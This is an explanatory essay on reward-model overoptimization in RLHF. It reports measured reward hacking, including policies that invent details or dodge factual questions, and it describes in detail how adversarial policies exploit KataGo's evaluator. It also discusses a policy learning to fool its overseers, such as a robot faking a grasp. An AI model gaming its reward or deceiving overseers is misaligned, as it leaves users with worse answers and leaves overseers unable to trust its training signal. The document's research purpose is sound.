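Suppose that p is 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 10,000, one in every thousand of the new policy's answers is of this kind, compared with one in a trillion for the starting policy. This raises the average score by at least 10 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. With t = 1 million, the same gain requires 0.0003 nats. The true reward barely changes, because at least 999 answers in a thousand come from the same distribution as before. If p were light-tailed, such as e^(−t), the gain would require about 10 nats with either threshold.

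Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true reward itself has no upper limit.

They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and found that most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They searched for unusual token sequences with high scores but did not find an efficient exploit. Using the best such sequence in 1% of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

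The theorem therefore shows what could happen, but it probably doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline came from dependence between the error and the true reward, since the features that earn an undeserved score may also make an answer worse. In their example, only middling answers have errors, and those errors are light-tailed and average zero. The highest scores still go almost entirely to middling answers, because a large error is more common than an excellent answer. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

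Penalizing Rényi divergence of order 2 instead of KL divergence could prevent the failure in the theorem. This divergence is the logarithm of the mean squared ratio of new to old probabilities, with the mean taken over the old policy. It penalizes huge ratios much more than KL divergence does. In the example with p = 1/t³, the penalty would be 13.8 nats for the threshold of 10,000 and 18.4 nats for 1 million, so it would rise instead of fall as exploits became more extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-level attacks on the reward, a Rényi penalty kept the score closer to the true reward than a KL penalty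 did.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

Newer experiments show that overoptimization shrinks as reward models get larger and train on more comparisons, but does not disappear. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the true reward. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score from the reward model used in training had no matching gain in true reward. In one run, this share was only 7% at step 50.

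The true reward mostly leveled off, never falling more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and the true reward did fall further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. That result would also be expected if the penalty works like early stopping.

Although the average stayed level, the policies still behaved badly in some ways. Neither kind of reward model in these runs could check facts. The Qwen reward model tended to give higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. The two sets of policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

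Agreement with a user's wrong answer, by contrast, did not grow. The reward models failed to penalize it but did not score it higher. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because training amplified the errors that raised the policy's score and left this one roughly unchanged.

Training reward models on more comparisons reduced the share of the score gain that had no matching true gain. In best-of-n tests by Wang and colleagues with 64 samples, that share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. As a rough guide, bounds derived by Aouad and colleagues imply that the useful number of samples grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of comparisons and at most in proportion to that number. A hundred times as many comparisons would then support 10 to 100 times as many samples.

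Using a larger reward model also helps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. Training against larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

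Accuracy on a fixed test predicted policy quality less well. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict, yet in seven of eight comparisons the policies trained against them peaked at a lower quality. One partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, similarly warns that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. It advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model into their own setup rather than simply download the model. This advice makes sense if a reward model has to suit the outputs of the particular policy.

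In the story-writing experiments, larger policies may also have found one judge's weaknesses sooner, which Gao and colleagues had expected but not observed. With this 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked near step 130 and the one with 4 billion near step 320, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better.

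All these results rely on a learned gold model, which can have its own errors. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line, and the gold model still gave them high scores. Human readers might have thought the stories were getting worse as their gold scores rose. The policies were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the effect has shrunk in the models that companies deploy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the pattern has been consistent across model sizes and alignment methods, and that retraining reward models slows it with diminishing gains.

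### How separate the policy really is

The policy is hardly separate from the reward model at the start of training, but optimization separates them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the initial policy wrote the answers in the comparison data, so the reward model had learned to score exactly the kind of output that policy produced. In OpenAI's summarization project, the reward model started as a copy of the summarizing model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the policy's outputs typically match the reward model's training data only for the first training step.

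A policy built from the same pretrained model as its reward model might still share its blind spots, which might make them easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this by pairing policies with reward models from the same family and from different ones, all trained on the same comparisons. Reward models favored their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but this advantage existed before any optimization and did not grow. After reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of 4 nats, the share of the score gain not matched by a true gain differed by 0.2 percentage points between same-family and mixed pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

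Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy's own probabilities, relative to the starting model's, act as the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, as judged by GPT-4, the quality of policies trained with DPO and similar methods follows the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

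The word "policy" also doesn't fit best-of-n, which overoptimizes without training a policy. In all these cases, selection favors outputs unlike those in the comparison data, while the judgments behind the score stay fixed. A game engine in a match also selects moves with a network that has stopped learning, so if this version of the argument is right, game evaluators should have exploitable errors too.

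## The case that game evaluators fail too: the attacks on KataGo

KataGo's evaluator has exploitable errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two opponents solely to beat KataGo. Both play Go so badly that a novice can defeat them, but one won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human player. This is the main evidence for the view that game evaluators are no sounder than reward models.

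### The rules that matter

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

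At the end of a Go game, each side counts the points it controls. Human players first agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture if play continued, and remove them. Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, skip this step. Each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and for every empty point in a region that touches only its own stones, so one dead enemy stone can prevent a side from scoring the empty points in a large region. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which first removes stray stones from areas whose surrounding groups are provably safe from capture.

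### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo's weights stayed fixed throughout the attack. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but not its weights. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass.

The training resembles AlphaZero's, except that the attacker plays against KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learns only from positions where it is its own turn to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

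The tree search also had to change. AlphaZero's search uses the program's own network to choose moves for both sides, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy, but the attacker's network would predict KataGo's moves poorly. At the attacker's turns, the modified search still follows the usual selection formula. At KataGo's turns, it samples a move from KataGo's policy output. To value a move, the search averages only the evaluations made at the attacker's turns and the results of finished games.

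The modified search measures how well a move works against KataGo, while an ordinary search measures how well it works against the best defense. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply, to which its policy output gives a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would concentrate on that reply and value the trap at about −1, a loss. The modified search tries the reply in only 2% of its visits, so it values the trap at 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96.

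Drawing KataGo's moves from its policy output treats KataGo as if it never searched. A more accurate method runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the attacker's search tree, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler method and gave the attacker 600 visits per move.

Each attacker started from random weights, with a network that needs about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's for each evaluation. It would have lost almost every game against the full program and learned little about how to win, so Wang and colleagues had it play weaker versions first. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training. One attacker played six of these networks, all without search, and moved on to the next whenever it won more than half its games. The other went through 28 stages, first against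 11 successive networks without search, then against the last of them with search, which doubled at each stage from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

### Winning by passing

The first attacker claims one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest, where KataGo dominates. Human players would call the scattered stones dead and award KataGo an easy win. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. KataGo scores no points for the empty points around the scattered stones, while the attacker's corner counts in full.

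The attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 processor), at most 0.13% of the 15,881 or more used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, of which KataGo lost 247. After KataGo's last stone, its value output always gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although it was one move from losing by about 86 points. The positions are not inherently hard for a neural network to judge, since the value output of the attacker's much smaller network gave the attacker a 98.6% chance of winning, close to the true rate of 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged these games because they looked so different from its self-play games.

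A little search defeats the passing attack. The attacker won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. This rose to 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search accurately, but fell to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, and the attack stopped working at 32. So little search is probably enough because the refutation is only one move away. Once KataGo passes, the attacker's pass ends the game, and the search gets the true result from the rules.

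Lan, Zhang and colleagues (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, 2022) object that this attacker wins only because of an unusual way of scoring, and would lose under realistic judging. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules, received them as an input and had its options for human-style play switched off. This is enough to show that the evaluator was wrong about the game it was playing. But the objection is partly fair, because the error concerns when to stop playing and is little evidence of how well KataGo evaluates the fight for territory.

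Wang and colleagues then removed the weakness by hand, barring KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own safe territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was nearly as strong as the original in ordinary play. But the new rule created another weakness, because in some positions every move except passing loses points. Another attacker, trained from an early KataGo network, learned to set up those positions.

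### Capturing a ring of stones

The main attacker trained against the version of KataGo that could not pass early, and it found a weakness that does not depend on scoring. Its games usually go like this:

1. The attacker places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. The group looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. Over many moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere, although it could still save the ring.
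4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calls this the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, describes a typical example in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, which Pelrine considers a fair assessment for a strong human. KataGo could have saved its ring until the attacker played move 189. According to Pelrine, a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

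The cyclic attack also works on the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

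The last two rows come from few games. The 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at one million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million, so it is unclear from these games whether the last tenfold increase in search helped. But the fall from 97.3% is too large to be due to chance. The largest searches also ran on many parallel threads (1,024 at ten million visits), which makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker.

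The attacker usually wins or loses by a wide margin. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records from the same project, lists eight games at ten million visits. The attacker won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the capture succeeds.

Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker played less than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training, but many of them took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching deeply. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the KataGo version that could not pass early, when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The attack was a large project and took far more compute than the passing attack.

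### What the value output missed

In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. Its confidence then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. These predictions came from searches of 4,096 visits, so lookahead had failed to correct the network's error. The attacker's predictions changed more slowly and were less confident.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in positions with a ring, breaking the ring without changing the safety of the groups or the best move. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently. Inside the network, the two versions produced similar activity up to a late layer, where a few channels diverged sharply.

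David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may overrate the safety of a ring because it counts the same liberties several times. The network works out a group's liberties by passing information from point to point along its stones. In a ring, that information may keep circulating, and the network would then add liberties it had already counted. The experiments on broken rings fit this explanation but do not prove it.

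This error is hard for search to correct because the ring stays on the board throughout the branches the search explores. To correct the error, the search has to reach the capture, or come close enough that the network no longer misjudges the position.

The attacker adapted to this during training. About 40% of the way through, it was winning by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, with or without a ring. This beat KataGo without search but almost never beat it with 4,096 visits. The attacker later settled on rings, and near the end of training it began to set traps that took more moves to work. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by an earlier attacker against KataGo with modest search and 25 wins by the final attacker against KataGo with ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in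 the second.

### Why the wins do not show general skill

The attackers can beat KataGo without being better Go players overall. Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would make the attacker far stronger than any human if its skill were general.

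The team also let the public play the cyclic attacker on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Professionals would easily beat such a player, and KataGo beats professionals, yet KataGo loses to the attacker. A single scale of strength cannot explain these results, so the attacker must be winning by exploiting something specific to KataGo.

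The attacker's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage, and it might have won a few more games with a better model of people. The conclusion still holds, because a strong player can beat a novice without predicting the novice's mistakes.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic attacker only against KataGo, then tested it on two other superhuman programs. In these games, its search still predicted moves as if the opponent were KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but top human players almost never beat either program, and a novice-strength player should not win at all.

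People transferred the attack much more successfully. Pelrine learned it by studying the attacker's games, then played without computer help. *Human games* reports wins against KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on KGS. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

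These wins make it unlikely that the attacker had merely memorized sequences of moves that confuse one network, because Pelrine used a general plan that also worked on programs that other teams had trained. *Vision transformer*, also from the project, adds Sai, Golaxy and FineArt to the list of vulnerable programs. All of them use convolutional networks, which process the board through small overlapping patches, and this could have been the common cause. The team therefore trained a Go program with a transformer instead. It was slightly below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits and was still vulnerable to the original attack.

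### A similar attack on AlphaZero

A group at DeepMind independently developed a similar method. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues estimated how badly a fixed program can lose to an opponent that knows its policy. Finding the perfect opponent is impossible in a game as large as Go, so they trained an approximate one. Its win rate gives a lower limit on how exploitable the program is, because the best possible attacker would win at least as often. Like Wang and colleagues, they used the target's policy output to choose the target's moves in the attacker's search.

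They attacked two AlphaZero-style Go programs that used 800 visits per move. The first program's value network was trained on final results, while the second's learned partly from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second program won about 77% of the games between the two, but it was more exploitable. It lost about 40% of games to the attacker trained against it, whereas the first lost only about 20%.

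Attackers trained against increasingly deep searches did much better. Timbers and colleagues report win rates of around 90% with this method. Wang and colleagues interpret these results as win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits was between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman, so these results are weaker evidence about superhuman programs than the attack on KataGo.

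A commenter on the forum post by Gleave and colleagues pointed out that an earlier version of the DeepMind paper attributed the wins to a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passes at the end of the game. This sounds much like the passing attack on KataGo. If it was the same kind of error, the two projects found it independently, but only Wang and colleagues showed that a program could also lose heavily for other reasons.

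### Errors two stones away from ordinary games

Lan and colleagues looked for errors without training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that did not change who was winning, generally inside territory that already belonged to one side. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check that the extra stones were harmless and that the program under test then made a serious error in estimating its winning chances or choosing a move. KataGo could also misjudge the altered position, so the researchers made it consider the move that had been best before the change.

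Each game had about 600,000 altered positions, and an attack counted as a success if any of them worked. By this standard, KataGo's network without search failed in all 19 of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. The results with search and up to two added stones were as follows.

| KataGo's visits | Games with a badly wrong evaluation | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
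| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The method searches through hundreds of thousands of candidates for one failure, so these are not failure rates for a typical position. They do show that serious errors exist very close to ordinary games, and that 50 visits do not remove them. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm every losing move made without search, but only 70% of those made with it, because the mistakes that remained were subtler.

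Stronger programs were not consistently harder to attack. KataGo is by far the strongest of the four programs that Lan and colleagues tested, and its choice of move was the hardest to corrupt. But its estimate of who was winning was easier to corrupt than the estimates of two weaker programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The attacks worked partly because of how the networks use the history of the game. KataGo's input includes the most recent moves, and the added stones appeared there as if the players had just chosen them. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, attacks with a single added stone succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%.

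Wang and colleagues criticize the test because the altered history implies that KataGo itself has just played a pointless move. They add that anyone who could force KataGo to play a chosen move would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find a way to steer a program into their positions. Their work therefore shows that errors exist close to normal play, but not that an opponent can reach them. The cyclic attack shows that an opponent can reach some errors, though in positions that ordinary games rarely produce.

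### What self-play leaves uncorrected

KataGo still overrated its rings after more than 56 million self-play training games. In theory, self-play should protect a program against this kind of attack, because idealized versions of it converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues also expect real self-play to remove the easy exploits.

A likely reason is that self-play corrects only the errors that the program's own copy can exploit. A copy that also rates a ring as safe is unlikely to attack it, so game results do not lower the mistaken estimate. Rings are also rare in ordinary games. The attacker avoids both problems because it learns from its own results against KataGo and can produce a ring in almost every game.

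Those who hold this view infer that an evaluator can be strong in self-play and still have errors that appear only when a different optimizer chooses the positions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier use of either exploit. If the inference is right, a reward model's good results on ordinary outputs might be equally poor evidence of how well it will score outputs from a policy trained against it.

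The inference holds for the cyclic attack but not for every error. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost all its games to a simple script that placed stones at random and passed when that would win. Go programs also misread ladders (long forced chases across the board) in ordinary games, and KataGo's developer had already dealt with this by giving the network a separate ladder calculation as an input. A trained attacker is most useful for finding errors that people would miss even after watching many games.

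*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, argues in its title that a program strong human players can beat is not superhuman. Whether that is right depends mostly on the definition of "superhuman". KataGo with search is still much better than any human against opponents who try to play good Go, but it can lose to someone who knows the cyclic attack even when it starts with a nine-stone advantage. Ratings measure a program's average strength, not how well it holds up against its worst opponent.

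### More search still helped KataGo

The attacks are weaker evidence against search itself. With the same evaluator, the attacker's win rate fell from 100% to 72% as KataGo's visits increased from none to ten million. If deep search mainly amplified the evaluator's errors, an attacker that exploited those errors should have won at least as often against deeper searches.

This comparison is complicated because the attacker's search assumes that KataGo replies without searching, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also happen to build fewer rings when it searches more deeply, without judging them any better. To separate these explanations, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more time on the same positions.

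| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The attacker plays no part in this test, so search must have improved KataGo's judgment directly. The sample is small, and all ten positions came from losses, which guaranteed the zero in the first row but not the steady improvement afterwards.

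Search also can't fix every failure. Wang and colleagues took five more positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search each position for a billion visits, about a hundred times more than computer Go tournaments typically allow. It still chose a losing move in all five. These were hard cases, chosen because a large search had already failed on them, but an attacker only needs to reach one such position per game.

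The attacker's win rate declines partly because KataGo improves and partly because the attacker makes mistakes. It lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and in 5 of those losses it blundered from a winning position. In all five positions, the attacker found the right move once its own search simulated KataGo's search as well as KataGo's policy, which took between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The published rates are therefore lower limits on how often KataGo can lose at these settings.

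They also apply only to a KataGo that has stopped learning. The developer has since started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, and the resulting networks learned to beat the original attacker. However, *Early adversarial training* reports that training the attacker further allowed it to win again.

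## Whether the Go attacks are a model of what happens in RLHF

Some of the researchers who attacked KataGo argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI, 2023) that RLHF is open to the same kind of failure. They distinguish the main system, which developers want to use, from helpers, which are other models that help to train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is the helper. Training rewards the policy for high scores however it gets them, so it also rewards exploiting the reward model's errors.

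The argument assumes that helpers have exploitable errors and that training pushes the main system to exploit them. KataGo is good evidence for the first premise. The second depends on what the training rewards, which differs between the Go attacks and RLHF.

### How exposed each kind of helper is

The FAR.AI researchers rated several training methods on whether the main system could exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to. They label the ratings as subjective, and the ratings are not based on measurements.

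| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and other training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge outputs that are hard to judge) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification, starting from imitation | High | Low | Medium |
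| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to exploit the helper's errors depends on computing power and on how much access it has to the helper. It might have only rough information about how the helper works, or be able to query it, or have its weights. The main system doesn't need to be intelligent, because the optimization algorithm searches for the errors, and very simple algorithms can find errors in much more complicated networks.

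The main system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper whenever the helper's output is the training signal. Imitation gives it little to exploit, since training only rewards it for matching the examples. The closest equivalent is overfitting, which is fairly harmless, but imitation alone only reaches about human performance. An auditing tool that checks a finished model sends it no training signal. Some pressure to exploit the tool returns if developers adjust the training and retry after each failed check, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by reusing it.

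Iterated amplification matters most for the comparison with game programs. It starts with a model that imitates people and can put sub-questions to copies of itself. A new model then learns to give the resulting answers directly, and the cycle repeats. The system needs good answers from the copies, which are the helpers here, so it has an incentive to avoid questions they are likely to get wrong. But it is also well placed to find their weak spots, because it shares them, so the researchers rate its ability to exploit them as high. They add that recognizing a misleading question may be easier than inventing one, which would favor the defense.

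Even so, a bad answer can cause errors in the later steps that build on it. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of giving a misleading answer, a tree of 100 questions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so one bad evaluation has little effect, but a chain of reasoning that relies on a false sub-answer may have no such protection.

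*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this method to AlphaZero's training, in which search amplifies the network and the network then learns to reproduce the result. Although the paper uses KataGo as a warning about reward models, its ratings imply that, if the comparison holds, AlphaZero has a low incentive to exploit its own evaluator and RLHF has a high one.

However, the comparison is loose, because a system that consults copies of itself might be able to identify which questions would mislead them. MCTS can't do this, so it relies on low priors and lookahead.

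### What each optimizer is rewarded for

| | Attack on KataGo | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The attacker | The policy |
| Where its reward comes from | Results of games under the rules | Scores from the reward model |
| Which evaluator is wrong | The opponent's value network | The reward model itself |
| Which errors pay | KataGo overrates its own position | The reward model overrates the policy's output |
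| How the error does harm | KataGo relies on it and plays badly | Training makes the overrated output more common |
| What the optimizer can query | KataGo's network, on any position | Scores for the outputs it samples |

The attacker's training signal is correct, because the rules of Go decide whether it has won. The faulty evaluator is part of its opponent. In RLHF, the faulty evaluator supplies the training signal, so the policy's reward can rise while its answers get worse.

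An attacker trained on KataGo's evaluation in the middle of the game, instead of on the final result, would be a better Go counterpart to an RLHF policy than the real attacker is. When its ring is half surrounded, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99%. On the scale from −1 to +1, that is −0.98 for the attacker, who is about to capture the ring and earn a true reward of +1. Training on KataGo's evaluation would therefore teach the attacker to avoid the real attacker's best trap. It would instead look for positions that KataGo overrates in the attacker's favor, perhaps by building large rings of its own.

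### Which conclusions carry over

The Go attacks show that a network can be excellent on average and still make enormous errors, and that training that rewards finding those errors can find them. The FAR.AI researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Unlike a typical reward model, KataGo is designed mainly to resist an opponent, since Go is a zero-sum game, and it also has search to protect it.

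There is also direct evidence that reward models have large errors. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, reward models for language models still give high scores to some gibberish, even after training on fresh comparisons, so developers need a KL penalty. This is better evidence that reward models are exploitable than any analogy with Go.

The attacks do not show that a player's search seeks out errors in its own evaluator. KataGo does choose moves that its value network overrates, including the ones that complete the ring, but it does so because an opponent has lured it into that position. Rings are rare in KataGo's self-play, but that doesn't settle whether its search seeks out such errors. Both players evaluate a ring as safe, so KataGo would gain nothing by its own estimate from building one on purpose.

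The small Pac-Man game that Hamrick and colleagues studied provides better evidence of a search misled by its own evaluator. Rewards fell when the search became very long, even though nobody had trained an attacker.

We can infer little about RLHF from the attacker's win rates, which measure how often an attacker can bring about one decisive mistake in a long game. To exploit an error in the reward model, an RLHF policy has to reach it through gradual changes to its outputs, and the gain in score has to outweigh any KL penalty. Only experiments on reward models, such as those by Gao and colleagues, can show how often this happens.

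Developers can also correct a reward model while the policy trains, whereas KataGo's weights stayed fixed. The FAR.AI researchers accept that this helps, but they say the policy may find new errors faster than people can correct the old ones, and may also learn to fool those people. They cite a system that learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it.

### Whether a well-built agent looks for high scores

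Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that evaluators will have exploitable errors. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that can withstand an agent as capable as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent. But Turner thinks these errors are fatal only for agents that search for whatever plan gets the highest score, because such an agent needs an evaluator that is right about every plan it might come up with, including the most misleading ones. Turner thinks that nobody should build such an agent and that a competent agent would not plan that way.

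Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her child to do well at school. She could make the child care about what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. A child who cares about her judgment has a reason to fool her, while one who cares about working hard may be mistaken about what that requires but has no reason to look for ways to fool anyone.

Turner argues that people mostly plan like the second child. They consider a few options, often no more than three, which come from habits that have worked before. They don't search every conceivable plan for the one that would feel most convincing. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid such a search, because it would expect the winning plan to be one that had fooled it.

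The second child can still make mistakes. One commenter imagined the child reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to perform brain surgery to cure distraction. Turner agreed that this could happen but said the child would at least not be looking for such errors on purpose.

Another commenter thought the same problem would return in a different form, because an agent that cares about making diamonds still needs a concept of what counts as a diamond. If a cheaper process leaves impurities, the agent gains by deciding that impure diamonds count, so searching for efficiency leads it to look for loopholes in its own concept. A defender of Turner's view answered that an agent that cares about diamonds would want to protect the concept, and might set a limit on impurities before changing the process. Both agents would then be trying to avoid errors, but neither would notice an error that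 was already in the concept when the developers instilled it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. Reward instead strengthens the computations that led to it. For example, rewarding a model for picking up trash would strengthen the computations that recognize trash, move toward it and put it away. On this view, an RLHF policy that writes helpful answers may have learned only to write helpful answers, without modeling the evaluator or aiming to please it. Turner's argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, so it does not rule out reward models in training.

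AlphaZero is an exception, because its search explicitly looks for moves that lead to high evaluations. In this respect it is closer than an RLHF policy to the design Turner warns against, yet longer searches usually improve its play. Looking for high scores is therefore not enough to cause a failure. AlphaZero considers only a small fraction of the possible continuations, as Turner would recommend, but an RLHF policy can also sample only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

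### What an actor learns from its critic

An online exchange about Turner's argument focused on actor-critic training. In this method, one network (the actor) chooses actions, a second network (the critic) rates them, and training makes the actor more likely to choose highly rated actions. RLHF has the same basic structure if the policy is the actor and the reward model is the critic.

The defender of Turner's view gave the example of an agent that earns money by doing tasks. Its critic would rate counterfeiting money as highly as earning it, but the agent never counterfeits during training. The critic therefore never scores counterfeiting, and no update makes the actor more inclined to counterfeit, however high the rating would have been. The actor has learned to respond to the signs that came before real payments, not to search every possible plan for the one the critic would rate highest.

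For training that uses only the critic's scores, this follows from the mathematics. If two reward models gave identical scores to every output the policy sampled, and all the random choices were the same, PPO would make identical updates with either one, however much they disagreed about other outputs. The control runs by Lyu and colleagues are consistent with this, because policies that had not already learned to write worthless answers did not exploit the judge in 300 steps.

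A skeptic in the exchange replied that the actor learns the critic's errors along with everything else. If the critic scores blue diamonds slightly too high, training pushes the actor a little harder toward actions that obtain them. If the actor later has access to blue paint, and is intelligent and flexible enough, it might start painting diamonds. It never painted anything in training, but it learned to favor blue, and painting is a much more effective way to get it. On this account, a small, frequent error in training can cause a large one later.

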